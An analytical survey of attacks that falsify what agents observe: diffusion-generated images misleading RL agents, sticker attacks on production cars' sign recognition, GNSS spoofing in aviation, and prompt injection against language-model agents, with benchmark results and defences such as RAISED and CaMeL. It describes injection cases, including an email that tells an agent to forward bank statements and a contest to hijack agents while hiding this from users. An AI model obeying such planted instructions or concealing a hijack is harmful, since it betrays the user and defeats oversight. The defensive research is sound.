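An attacker who can replace a whole camera image has no reason to make it look strange. For example, a car's camera feed could show an ordinary picture of an empty road while a pedestrian is crossing. Semantic manipulation is any change to what an observation indicates about the world, whatever its size in pixels or sensor units. Most image certificates instead address small changes that alter a network's output while the picture still shows the same scene.

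### Size and meaning

Suppose a colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, with values from 0 to 1, shows a distant pedestrian 8 pixels wide and 20 tall. The pedestrian differs from the background by 0.3 in each colour value.

| Change | Largest change to any value | Total length | Pedestrian still visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| An attack that alters every value by 4/255 | 0.016 | 6.1 | Yes |
| Painting background over the pedestrian | 0.3 | 6.6 | No |
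| Brightening the whole picture slightly | 0.05 | 19.4 | Yes |

The first two changes are about equally long, but only the second removes the pedestrian. The brightening is three times as long and makes no difference to a driver. The largest change to any single value happens to rank these three sensibly, but it can be large even for a picture that has only been shifted by one pixel.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*, define a change of meaning differently. They call an image valid if the agent could encounter it in its environment. An altered image has a changed meaning if the nearest valid image is not the true one, and it is realistic if some valid image is close to it. This definition still uses pixel distance, but to measure how far an image is from the nearest valid one.

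The definition is broad enough to count moving the pedestrian one pixel to the left as a change of meaning, although the car should brake either way. Nobody can list all the valid images, so Sun and colleagues had to approximate the distance with a neural network.

### Do small limits describe real attackers?

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, looked for a real product or service whose attacker would have to keep a change indistinguishable from a given original, and found no compelling example. The attackers they describe face other constraints:

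- Someone who illegally streams a boxing match must keep it watchable, but the viewers will tolerate cropping and borders.
- A spammer must deliver an advertisement, but can design the image from scratch.
- A banned visitor who wants to get past face recognition must look like a real person to the guards, but can look like anyone.
- A thief unlocking a stolen phone can show it anything.

Many researchers imagine an attacker who subtly alters a stop sign to fool self-driving cars. Gilmer and colleagues reply that knocking the sign over is easier, requires no knowledge of machine learning and always works. Cars have to cope with missing signs anyway, because wind also blows signs over.

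An attacker may also change nothing and hope that the classifier gets an ordinary picture wrong. Many defences, including adversarial training, can make this easier because they lower accuracy on unaltered pictures.

Gilmer and colleagues tested a leading defence for handwritten digits, which other researchers had failed to break when changes were limited to 0.3 per pixel. They ignored the limit and changed only the background, so that a person could still read the digit. The defence failed on every picture. Drawing a random line across the image also defeated it, typically within six tries.

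Carlini, Athalye and colleagues agree in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) that the small-norm model is "highly limited". They defend it because it is precise enough for researchers to test claims against, and because a system that fails against small changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic attackers. *RobustBench* (2020), a public benchmark of defences, also describes robustness to small changes as necessary but not sufficient. *Is Certifying $\ell_p$ Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) adds that nobody can formalise similarity of meaning, and that robustness to small changes is the foundation for robustness to other kinds of change.

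This reply is convincing when the attacker can edit pixels, because small edits are then among the available options. It is less convincing when the attacker can only place objects in front of a camera and cannot produce most pixel patterns. Even as a minimum, the standard is hard to meet. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) reports that progress towards perfect scores on RobustBench has stalled in recent years.

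The minimum also comes with a loss of ordinary accuracy. Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of both the critique and the reply, suggested weighing that loss against how often attackers are present. In his example, one defence was better than none only if attackers of the assumed kind were present at least 7.1% of the time.

Carlini and colleagues explicitly exclude changes that alter an input's meaning. This makes sense for a classifier, because if someone turns a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog, "dog" is the right answer. But an agent that interprets a false picture correctly can still cause harm, for example by running over a pedestrian the picture doesn't show.

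### Certificates for rotation, brightness and blur

Some certificates limit a physical quantity instead of the change in pixels. Write T(x, θ) for picture x after a change of amount θ, such as a rotation by θ degrees. A rotation certificate might state:

for every θ from −10° to 10°, the network gives T(x, θ) the same answer as x

Such a certificate can cover changes far beyond any small pixel limit because only one number varies. For brightness, a designer can adapt randomized smoothing by brightening or darkening each copy of the picture by a random amount, with standard deviation σ, instead of adding noise to every value. Brightening by 0.03 and then by 0.02 is the same as brightening by 0.05, so the earlier proof still holds with the brightness change in place of the distance. If σ is 0.1 and 99% of copies get the same answer, that answer holds for every uniform change below 0.23, as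 long as no pixel reaches full black or white. In the 224 × 224 photograph, a change of that size has a total length of about 90.

Gaussian blur adds up in a similar way, since two blurs in a row equal one stronger blur. Rotation is harder because the software has to fit the rotated picture back onto the pixel grid. Two rotations of 5° therefore differ slightly from one of 10°, and the proof has to bound that difference. Alternatively, the designer can divide the range of angles into narrow slices, bound every pixel's value within each slice, and run verification software on those bounds.

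These certificates cover only the changes they specify. No such rotation, blur or change in brightness turns a clear picture of a pedestrian into a clear picture of an empty road. The certificate also applies to whatever picture the agent receives, so if that picture falsely shows an empty road, the certificate proves that the car would keep driving when given a slightly brighter version of it.

A designer could add "a pedestrian may be missing from the picture" to the perturbation model. Then any picture that shows an empty crossing could have been taken at an occupied one, so a car that relied on the camera alone would have to stop at every crossing. Changes in brightness do not cause this problem, because they do not change the right action.

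### Generated images that mislead trained agents

Sun and colleagues tested semantic manipulation on agents that use images to play video games or drive a simulated car. Their attacker has access to the true state at every step and knows the agent's policy and defences.

The false images come from a diffusion model, a neural network that generates pictures by gradually removing noise. It learned from normal runs to predict the next frame from the previous four frames and actions. During an attack, the method steers the model towards frames that make the agent choose a bad action. A second network, trained to reproduce normal frames, makes larger errors on unusual ones, and the method uses these errors to guide the image back towards something realistic.

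The attack has two versions. One builds on the true history and changes a detail, such as by removing a pedestrian from a crossing. The other builds on the false frames the agent has already seen, creating an imagined sequence in which, for example, the car has already passed the crossing.

Three of the five defences tested, SA-DQN, WocaR-DQN and CAR-DQN, train the agent to withstand small pixel changes. The other two, DP-DQN and DMBP, use their own diffusion models to infer the true image. Without an attack, the unprotected agent scored 34.1 in Freeway, a game about crossing a busy road, and 40.3 in the driving simulator. The table gives average rewards over ten runs with an attack at every step.

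| Defence | Freeway, changed detail | Freeway, imagined sequence | Driving, changed detail | Driving, imagined sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2 | 12.2 | 9.8 | 6.2 |
| SA-DQN | 19.4 | 19.4 | 5.4 | 3.7 |
| WocaR-DQN | 20.2 | 20.2 | 5.2 | 5.1 |
| CAR-DQN | 10.2 | 15.0 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| DP-DQN | 21.8 | 10.6 | 18.8 | 4.8 |
| DMBP | 22.0 | 19.2 | 20.8 | 6.2 |

In the driving task, all three agents trained against small changes scored lower under attack than the unprotected agent. They may have been worse drivers even without an attack, but the main results give an unattacked score only for the unprotected agent. In Pong, the reward fell from a perfect 21 to −14 or lower for every agent. Sun and colleagues summarise the loss as more than 50%, but in Freeway, SA-DQN and WocaR-DQN scored only about 40% below the unprotected agent's normal score.

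Older attacks did much less damage to a strong defence. In Freeway, DP-DQN still scored between 28.5 and 29.4 when an attacker could change each pixel by up to 15/255, and 27.2 when the attack rotated the picture by one degree. The rotation changed the agent's action slightly more often than removing or adding details did (27% of steps against 23%) but reduced its reward less, so the actions caused by false content were more harmful on average.

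Seeing some true images helped agents a great deal against the first version of the attack. In the game Doom, the unprotected agent scored 75.4 without an attack. When the attacker changed details in at most a quarter of the frames and left the rest unaltered, five of the six agents scored at least 55. When the attacker altered every frame, all six scored below −100.

### A conflict between three aims

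Sun and colleagues argue that an attacker faces a "trilemma" between changing what the image means, keeping it consistent with what the agent has already seen, and staying close to the true course of events. No existing attack does well on all three.

| Attack | Changes the meaning | Fits the history | Stays close to the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small pixel changes or slight rotations | No | Yes | Yes |
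| A changed detail | Yes | Imperfectly | Mostly |
| An imagined sequence | Yes | Yes | No |

A defender can catch an attack in two ways. One is to check each frame against earlier ones, which would reveal a pedestrian who suddenly vanishes, though doing this automatically in a busy scene is difficult. The other is to compare the observations with a true image, since even one can expose a fabricated sequence that is perfectly consistent.

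The conflict has appeared in the attacks tested so far, but Sun and colleagues leave open whether a better attack could avoid it. One might, by leaving a pedestrian out of the images from the moment they should have come into view. The pedestrian would then never appear to vanish, and the rest of the scene could be accurate.

Simulating an action before taking it does not necessarily protect an agent from false observations. If the simulation starts from a false picture of the world, it can make a dangerous action look safe. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) call this a "predictive safety illusion" in their survey *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI*. For example, if an agent wrongly perceives a crossing as empty, its simulation may get the physics of an empty crossing right and still make it look safe to enter.

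### Traffic signs and production cars

Attacks that work in a simulator may not work on a car on the market. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four recent car models sold in the United States. They put stickers on stop signs and 25 mph signs to try to keep the cars from recognising them, while leaving the signs readable to people. The researchers had no access to the cars' software and designed the stickers using publicly available networks.

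Researchers tried 30 combinations of car, road sign and attack, three times each. Two combinations worked every time, both with stop signs and the same car, and the other 28 never worked. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the papers that introduced the attacks, which had mostly tested them on academic neural networks.

One possible reason is that three of the four cars kept a sign in memory after seeing it for one to three seconds, even when it had been out of sight for a minute, and deleted it only after passing its location. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work at every moment when the car could recognise the sign, whereas an attack that shows a fake sign has to work only once. If there are ten such moments and an attack has an independent 50% chance of working at each, it hides a sign on about 0.1% of approaches but gets a fake one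 accepted on about 99.9%.

Memory cannot explain all the failed attacks, though, because the car without this kind of memory resisted all six attacks on it. The stickers fooled only one car, and that car did have this memory. Differences between the cars' software and the public networks probably mattered too. The tests took place in sunshine at 5 mph and did not include fake signs.

Some false signs need no special pattern. Gilmer and colleagues mention shirts with road signs printed on them. A car's camera can recognise the sign on a shirt correctly, but the car should not obey it.

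### Jamming and spoofing in aviation

Pilots already deal with false observations in ordinary operation. Jamming leaves a satellite receiver without a reliable position, while spoofing feeds it counterfeit signals from which it calculates a wrong position or time. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, considers spoofing the greater safety risk in its bulletin *Global Navigation Satellite System Outage and Alterations* (2026). Crews usually notice jamming immediately but may take longer to notice spoofing.

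A designer can give an automated system a rule for a missing position, such as switching to ground beacons. A spoofed receiver still reports a position, so the rule never takes effect unless another source contradicts that position.

Both kinds of interference can affect several systems at once. EASA describes false warnings of terrain ahead that led some crews to climb rapidly without coordinating with air traffic control. A false clock can disrupt fuel calculations and cause an aircraft to discard messages from controllers. The errors can also outlast the interference. IATA, the airlines' trade association, analyzed data from about 370,000 flights in its *GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026) and found that receivers often took more than 30 minutes to recover.

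IATA recorded 28.1 losses of GPS signal per 1,000 flights in 2021, 56.1 in 2024 and a provisional 57.1 in 2025. These numbers measure jamming better than spoofing, because a receiver that accepts a counterfeit signal may not register a loss. IATA is still developing a separate measure for spoofing.

Incident reports cover both jamming and spoofing, but they depend on crews noticing and reporting the problem. According to IATA figures in Creamer Media's *IATA highlights current significant threats to civil aviation*, reported jamming rose by 67% from 2023 to 2025, and reported spoofing by 193%. RNT Foundation's *(Here to stay) Spoofing* (2026), which summarises an Aviation Week article, reports that EASA counted about 6,000 spoofing incidents in 2025, a quarter of them during approach. It also includes an estimate that the true number is 50 times higher.

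The upward trend has recently reversed in Latvia. According to LETA's *GPS traucējumu skaits Latvijas gaisa telpā desmit mēnešos samazinājies par 27,7%* (2026), a Latvian news agency report, the national air traffic provider counted 26 GPS disruptions in 2022 and 1,276 in 2025. It counted 848 in the first ten months of 2026, 27.7% fewer than in the same months of 2025. Latvia's civil aviation agency says the disruptions do not endanger flights, because aircraft have several systems to rely on.

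That protection depends on the other systems being independent of the satellites. EASA therefore advises airlines to check, before a flight enters an affected area, that backups for broken equipment do not rely on satellite signals. It also recommends comparing the satellite position with ground beacons, and satellite time with other clocks.

EASA (2026) lists 49 regions of affected airspace for the 30 days to 25 November 2026, ten of them marked for spoofing. One sign of spoofing is that an aircraft's reported positions imply an impossible speed. Checking for this catches a sudden jump to a false position, but not a gradual drift at a believable speed.

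In *GNSS Jamming and Spoofing*, an article for EASA's air operations community, Franklin (2026) writes that pilots who notice a problem may still not know at first whether their own equipment has failed or interference is affecting the wider airspace. No cockpit alert distinguishes jamming from spoofing, and their symptoms can look alike.

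## Language-model agents under faulty tools and under attack

A language-model agent gets most of its observations as text. It calls tools, which are programs that fetch a web page, open a file or look up a customer's order, and reads what they return. A faulty tool may return an error message, half a document or last year's price. Anyone who can edit the web page or send the user an email can control part of what the agent reads.

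Prompt injection is text that somebody places in material an agent reads so that the agent treats it as an instruction. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise the day's email, and one message contains an instruction to forward the user's bank statements to a stranger. *AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) divides what a model reads into the developer's instructions, the user's request, and data. The agent should obey the developer and the user and treat the data only as information, but models still fail to separate instructions from data.

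The mail server delivered that message exactly as its sender wrote it, so the channel is working. The agent can read the text correctly but must not obey it, as with the road sign printed on a shirt.

### Why a size limit does not work for text

A limit on the number of altered words would allow some of the worst changes and forbid many harmless ones. Deleting "not" from "do not approve this refund" reverses the right action, while adding ten pages of legal boilerplate usually makes no difference. The limit also would not describe the attacker, who can write an email of any length.

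Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues (2026) explain in *RAISED* that an agent told to ignore every instruction in a tool's output cannot finish some legitimate tasks. For example, a website may legitimately tell the agent to enter a code that it has just sent to the user's inbox. The same instruction on a fraudulent page would be an attack. Whether the instruction is harmful depends on who wrote it and what the user wanted, and the wording may not reveal either.

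A certified radius would mean little here, so most of the evidence comes from tests.

### Faulty tools and unclear requests

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentNoiseBench*, studied large logs of conversations between users and agents, and picked out faults that were common and costly. They added these to existing tests in two groups:

- **User noise:** vague requests, contradictory requests, irrelevant details, changes of subject, and questions that probe the limits of what the agent knows.
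- **Tool noise:** failed calls, incomplete responses, wrong facts, misleading content, and large amounts of useless content.

They tested 24 models. The table gives the average scores of four of them on τ²-bench, a set of customer-service tasks for shops, airlines and telephone companies. A perfect score is 1. All four models could reason at length before acting.

| Model | No added noise | User noise | Tool noise |
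|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.56 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| o3 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.57 |

Qwen3-Max had the best score without noise and the worst of the four under tool noise.

The "noise" consists of faults that another language model writes from a set of instructions, not random errors. The researchers revised those instructions to lower one reference agent's score as far as possible while keeping every task solvable. They then froze the instructions and used them for all the models. They give o3 as an example of a reference agent. If they used o3, the faults tuned to harm it did more damage to the other three models in the table.

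GPT-5.2's score of 0.61 is therefore hard to interpret as a safety figure. Ordinary tools probably fail in less harmful ways, so the score may be too pessimistic for everyday use. But it is not a lower bound on performance against an attacker who looks for GPT-5.2's own weaknesses. Every task also stays solvable, so the benchmark leaves out cases where the agent should stop because it can no longer trust its data.

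*AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar test of ten newer models. The researchers altered one of four things at a time: the user's request, the written procedures, the notes carried over from earlier work, or the tool descriptions. They altered each by removing information, adding irrelevant information or making the information wrong, which gives 12 kinds of fault. They applied these to 25 tasks from banking, consulting and law, and to 25 tasks that involve several software applications, but did not search for the most harmful version of each fault.

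Every model did worse on both sets of tasks. The average score fell by 21.8% on the professional tasks and 26.4% on the software tasks. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which scored highest on the unaltered professional tasks, fell from 88.0 to 47.0, while GPT-5.6-Sol fell only from 85.5 to 80.6. More capable models tended to lose less, but with ten models the trend was too weak to rule out chance. A model's robustness on one set of tasks barely predicted its robustness on the other.

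Rewriting a tool's description did the most harm, lowering agents' success about four times as much as adding or removing a tool. An agent can notice the error from a missing tool, but a tool with a false description still runs and returns a result. Pilots find spoofing harder to notice than jamming for the same reason.

Xu and colleagues also read 30 runs in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed a task that it had completed without the fault. In those runs, the model rarely questioned the altered information and often passed errors on without checking them.

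Neither benchmark contains planted instructions, so neither measures resistance to prompt injection.

### Training with faults

In *Learning to Act under Noise*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) added user and tool faults to the training of the open models Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B. Faults appeared in at most half of the practice runs. They became harder and more frequent once the model's success rate with faults was within five percentage points of its rate without them.

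On the retail part of AgentNoiseBench, the smaller model completed 24.1% of tasks before training. Training with faults raised this to 36.4%, compared with 31.8% for ordinary training of the same type. Both models also improved when the tests had no added faults.

The evaluation included no attacks. Among image classifiers, the network trained on random noise got essentially every picture wrong under attack, so it would be rash to assume that training on tool failures protects an agent from prompt injection. It could even make the agent more vulnerable, because an agent that has learned to look for a way around every failed call might be more willing to follow a false error message that suggests one.

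### False content and false trails

An attacker can mislead an agent without giving it any instructions. *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?* (Zhan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents POTEMKIN, a test system that alters what tools return. In one experiment, some of the passages the agent retrieved to check a claim were false. In another, the agent followed references between scientific papers, and some led to invented papers whose references formed loops. An agent can waste time in such a loop without accepting a false claim.

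The tests covered five models from 2024. The second and third columns show the share of verdicts that were wrong, leaving out cases where the agent declined to give one.

| Model | Wrong, no attack | Wrong, half the passages false | Entered a loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.0% | 36.2% | 25.3% |
| Llama-3-70B | 5.4% | 55.3% | 5.6% |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 58.0% | 94.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.7% | 66.2% | 74.7% |
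| Qwen2.5-72B | 6.8% | 76.2% | 96.1% |

Zhan and colleagues conclude that resistance to false content does not predict resistance to loops, but these figures only partly support that. Llama-3's apparent resistance to loops is misleading, because it used its tools properly in only eight runs and entered a loop in seven of them. Among the other four models, Claude did best in both experiments and Qwen did worst in both. However, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 swapped ranks between the experiments, and a designer who had tested GPT-4o only on false content would not have expected it to enter a loop in 95% of runs.

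With one false passage in ten, the average share of wrong verdicts rose from 7.9% to 40.2%. Three false passages raised it to 55.8%, and five to 57.9%. A passage counts as a sensor for a claim only if it bears on that claim, and the nine honest passages may have little bearing on the claim the false one addresses. The theorems about false sensors therefore don't guarantee that nine honest passages will outvote a false one.

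### Fixed attacks and attackers who adapt

A static evaluation uses attacks written before the test. In an adaptive evaluation, the attacker learns how the defence works, or sees how the agent responded, and changes the attack accordingly.

In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li compared how often attacks succeeded on the first attempt and over 15 rounds, using the same 21 scenarios. The attacker was a language model that could read the agent's earlier responses, while the agent remembered nothing between rounds. Between 0% and 1% of attacks succeeded on the first attempt, and between 8.3% and 19.0% succeeded over 15 rounds.

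Repeated attempts alone could account for much of that increase. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, at least one of 15 attempts would succeed about 14% of the time, even if the attacker learned nothing from the earlier ones. The reason hardly matters to someone who relies on the agent, since a real attacker can both keep trying and learn from failed attempts.

Attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6 in 8.3% of cases overall and against GPT-5.4 in 11.1%, which the paper treats as equivalent. In one scenario, however, they succeeded 60% of the time against Opus and 7% against GPT-5.4. The choice of attacker also mattered, since three attacking models together found up to 2.4 times as many different successful attacks as the best one alone.

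*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) makes the most thorough case against static tests. It adapts attacks to each of 12 published defences, some meant to stop prompt injection and others to stop users from getting harmful answers out of a model. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

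One defence, Spotlighting, marks which parts of the text the model should trust. Another, prompt sandwiching, repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. The fixed attacks in AgentDojo, a public set of everyday agent tasks, had success rates as low as 1% against these defences, but an automated search that adapted to each defence succeeded more than 95% of the time. The over 500 participants in an online competition also found 265 successful attacks against Spotlighting and 178 against prompt sandwiching.

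Nasr and colleagues gave the attacker plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken at all. Their figures show that a near-zero success rate for old attacks is very weak evidence about new ones. The figures don't show how much a break would cost a criminal, and a defence that makes attacks expensive may still be worth having.

Government testers had found the same with an earlier model. According to NIST, the US standards institute, an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted attacks from previous tests much better than its predecessor, but new attacks developed specifically for it succeeded far more often.

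Attackers can also try to keep the user from noticing. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) describes a competition run by the security company Gray Swan, in which participants had to hijack an agent and hide this from its user. The 464 participants made over 272,000 attacks on 13 models, and every model failed at least once. Users are poorly placed to notice such attacks because most see only the agent's final reply, not the actions that led to it.

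### A defence with a static threat model

RAISED, the defence by Dhouib and colleagues, trains a model to act as if the injected text were not there. It works as follows:

1. The original model invents tasks, solves them with simulated tools, and records the probability it gave to each possible next word (strictly, each word fragment).
2. The same model writes injected text and inserts it into the tools' outputs.
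3. A copy of the model reads either the clean or the altered outputs and learns to give the probabilities that the original gave on the clean ones.

Training aims to make the model behave on altered text as the original model does on clean text. Many of the invented tasks require the agent to follow legitimate guidance from a tool, because earlier training methods had taught models to distrust all such guidance. In one example, the original model used its tools to get a verification code and completed a password change. A model trained with an earlier method stopped to ask the user for the code, although its instructions were to finish the job alone.

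On AgentDojo, RAISED cut the success rate of attacks on a Gemma model from 39.5% to 1.0%. The share of tasks that the model completed under attack rose from 64.0% to 80.5%, and the share it completed without an attack fell by one percentage point. An earlier defence, SecAlign++, was just as robust but reduced the latter share by seven points.

Dhouib and colleagues state that their perturbation model consists of static attacks, in which the attacker chooses the injected text independently of the defended model. The 1.0% rate therefore applies to an attacker who has not tested anything on this model and makes only one attempt. Spotlighting also had a rate of about 1% against static attacks. RAISED changes the model itself and may resist adaptive attacks much better, but a static test cannot show whether it does.

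Readers comparing defences can easily miss the assumption about the attacker. Two papers can both report a 1% attack success rate on AgentDojo even though one replayed a fixed list of attacks and the other let an attacker revise each attack a hundred times.

### More attacks, less protection

Developers often collect successful attacks and train the next model to resist them. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports an experiment in which training on the larger of two collections gave weaker protection. Researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology ran two automated attack programs against a small model, Qwen3-4B. They trained one copy of the model on each program's successful attacks, then tested both copies with three unfamiliar attacks.

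| | PISmith | RL-Hammer |
|---|---|---|
| Practice tasks broken | 68.75% | 33.39% |
| Successful attacks collected | 7,132 | 4,282 |
| Test tasks hijacked after training, worst of three attacks | 19 of 40 | 11 of 40 |

A gap of eight tasks out of 40 could be chance, but the same pattern appeared in three of the researchers' four set-ups. The comparison is between two trained models, so it doesn't show that training on attacks is worse than no training. The two collections also differed in more than size. The researchers attributed the result partly to repetition. An attack program that finds a working trick tends to reuse it in new words, so the model trains on thousands of versions of a few attacks.

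Damianakis and Psounis cite another case, in which adding training attacks that clustered around two templates raised the success rate of an unfamiliar family of attacks from 25.7% to 30.7%.

PIPETTE, the system built for the Qwen experiment, rewards the attack program for finding a new technique and trains the agent to check, before each action, whether the action serves the user's request. According to Zorz, ready-made attacks on AgentDojo then succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average. Attackers who revised their text about 250 times still succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 test tasks. Those tasks were harder to defend than most, because the researchers had picked ones where simple attacks worked on the unprotected model. The trained Qwen3-4B also completed slightly more ordinary tasks than before (64.95% against 61.86%).

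### What developers report about their own models

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (December 2025) describes how the company uses an automated attacker trained by reinforcement learning to find weaknesses in its browser agent before criminals do. Developers also publish attack success rates, which depend heavily on the setting.

VentureBeat summarises Anthropic's figures for attacks on Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards.

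The success rates for repeated attempts could not be predicted from the 17.8% rate for a single attempt. More than a fifth of attacks were still failing after 200 attempts, whereas about 95% would have succeeded within 15 if each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance. This suggests that some situations are much easier to attack than others.

Newer models have done better. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the lowest attack success rate yet seen on a prompt-injection test by Gray Swan. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Claude Opus 5, released the following month, succeeded 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts on a general Gray Swan test, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8, and that none succeeded in 129 browser scenarios.

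This is real progress, but it doesn't show that the problem is solved. No attack succeeded in 129 scenarios, so the Clopper–Pearson method puts the upper limit on the attack success rate at 2.8%. That limit applies only to similar scenarios and attacks.

Damianakis and Psounis quote Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 5.5, which acknowledges this limit by warning that fixed sets of known attacks "can provide a false sense of security". Anthropic also reports that training taught early versions of the model to recognise injected text in tool results, but made them more likely to follow instructions planted in text that a user had pasted into the conversation.

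Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon also gives results for another model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, which withstood an adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios over 150 attempts. When the attacker had to use one particular technique, the model withstood the attack in only 36% of scenarios. The unrestricted attacker could have used that technique too, so its search fell well short of finding the worst case.

Adaptive attacks added little against one current model. Damianakis and Psounis attacked Claude Haiku 5.5 in 97 AgentDojo scenarios. Their own method, AutoPI, succeeded in six, compared with five for each of two attackers from earlier work and four for the benchmark's fixed attack. This gap between fixed and adaptive attacks is far smaller than the jump from 1% to over 95% for Spotlighting. Differences of one or two scenarios are too small to rank the attackers, and a stronger attacker might widen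 the gap.

### What an attack success rate measures

Most of these reports use some version of the same fraction:

attack success rate after k attempts = scenarios in which at least one of k attempts succeeds / all scenarios tested

The result depends on the model, k, the scenarios, the safeguards and the attacks. *ToolHazard* (Mou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 on 87 long tasks with six types of injected text. The attacks succeeded 1.18% of the time with the least effective type and 59.14% with the most effective, so a benchmark that used only one type could make the model look almost immune or highly vulnerable. Which model is more vulnerable also depends on the type. GPT-5 was more vulnerable than Gemini 3.1 Pro to the type that worked best on GPT-5, but less vulnerable to the type that worked best on Gemini.

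Leaving a technique out of a test can only make the model look safer or leave its result unchanged, as Damianakis and Psounis show with a simple inequality. Take the share of scenarios in which the model withstands each technique. Then

lowest share among the techniques tested ≥ lowest share among all techniques

The two sides are equal only if the test includes a technique that works as well as the best one available, and a high success rate does not show that it does. With 529 attempts per scenario against an open model, one attack strategy broke 67.0% of AgentDojo scenarios using 20 of the 34 techniques in the catalogue. Another broke only 42.9% but succeeded with 31 techniques. The first strategy is more useful for measuring how often attacks work, and the second for finding weaknesses to repair. Neither can find techniques that are missing from the catalogue.

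An attack success rate measured in tests is therefore neither a probabilistic guarantee nor a worst-case one. A probabilistic guarantee needs the distribution of attacks to stay the same after deployment, but attackers change their methods once they see what fails. A worst-case guarantee needs a proof that covers every attack in a set, and a test covers only the attacks that somebody tried. One successful attack proves that the model has a weakness, but even if every attack fails, the model may have a weakness that these attackers did not find.

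The figures can also overstate the danger. In AutoPI, the attacker knows the user's task and learns after every attempt whether it worked. Damianakis and Psounis call this "deliberately permissive", since a real attacker rarely knows so much and risks discovery with each failure. The success rate also counts every successful attack equally, whether the agent posts a silly message or transfers money.

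The number of agents that read a prompt injection matters as much as its success rate. If an injection works on one agent in 1,000 and an attacker puts it on a page that 100,000 agents visit, about 100 will follow it, unless something outside the model restricts what injected text can make them do.

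## Guarantees that limit actions instead of inputs

A designer can't list every email that might mislead a language-model agent, but can prove that no email will make the agent take certain actions. For example, if a payment tool can only pay three fixed accounts, no input can make it pay a fourth. Most useful limits are more complicated, because the right account or recipient changes with each request.

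### Separating the request from the data

In 2025 Debenedetti and colleagues presented CaMeL, the main design of this kind, in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. It builds on Simon Willison's idea of using two language models. One plans the work and never sees untrusted text, while the other reads untrusted text but has no tools. According to Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, it works like this:

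1. The planning model reads the user's request and writes a short program.
2. An ordinary interpreter runs the program and calls the tools.
3. When the program needs a fact from an email or web page, the reading model extracts it and returns it as a value, such as a date.
4. The interpreter labels each value with its source and with who may see it.
5. Before each tool call, a policy written in ordinary code checks the tool, its inputs and their labels, and allows or refuses the call.

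An instruction planted in an email may cause the reading model to return a wrong value to the program. It cannot add a step, because the planning model finished the program before any model read the email.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a similar system that can apply different rules to different parts of a tool call. For example, it can require a message's recipient to come from a trusted source but allow untrusted content in the text.

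### A forged invoice

Suppose a user asks an assistant to find the plumber's invoice and email the amount due to dana@example.com. The policy allows emails only to addresses in the user's request. A forger has replaced the invoice with one that gives the amount as £9,400 instead of £940 and tells the assistant to send the user's bank statements to a stranger. The policy guarantees that

for every invoice text s: recipients(run with s) ⊆ addresses in the user's request

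However long or cleverly designed s is, the guarantee rules out this assistant sending an email to an address that the user did not supply.

Dana may still receive a message with the false amount, £9,400, or with no amount at all. If the program copies free text from the invoice, the message could also ask Dana to pay into a new account. Dana might then send the money to the forger even though the guarantee was never breached.

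A stricter policy could require the whole message to come from trusted sources, but then the assistant could not do the task, because the amount appears only in the invoice. FIDES compromises by restricting the reading model's answer to a fixed form. If the answer must be a single number, the forger can't insert new bank details. If that number must also be below £1,000, the forger can overstate the bill by at most £60.

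### The cost in completed tasks

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes CaMeL as much more secure than Spotlighting and prompt sandwiching on AgentDojo, with a modest loss of completed tasks. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) found a larger loss when they ran CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks. They tried each task three times without an attack and paired it with nine attacks. They also tested their own agent, Randori. Some CaMeL runs did not finish, so the number of attacked runs varies.

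| System and model | Tasks completed without attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL without policies, GPT-5.2 | 32 of 48 | 1 of 240 |
| CaMeL without policies, MiMo-v2.5 | 34 of 48 | 4 of 382 |
| CaMeL with policies, GPT-5.2 | 18 of 48 | 0 of 231 |
| CaMeL with policies, MiMo-v2.5 | 18 of 48 | 0 of 357 |
| Randori, GPT-5.2 | 36 of 48 | 2 of 432 |
| Randori, MiMo-v2.5 | 31 of 48 | 0 of 432 |

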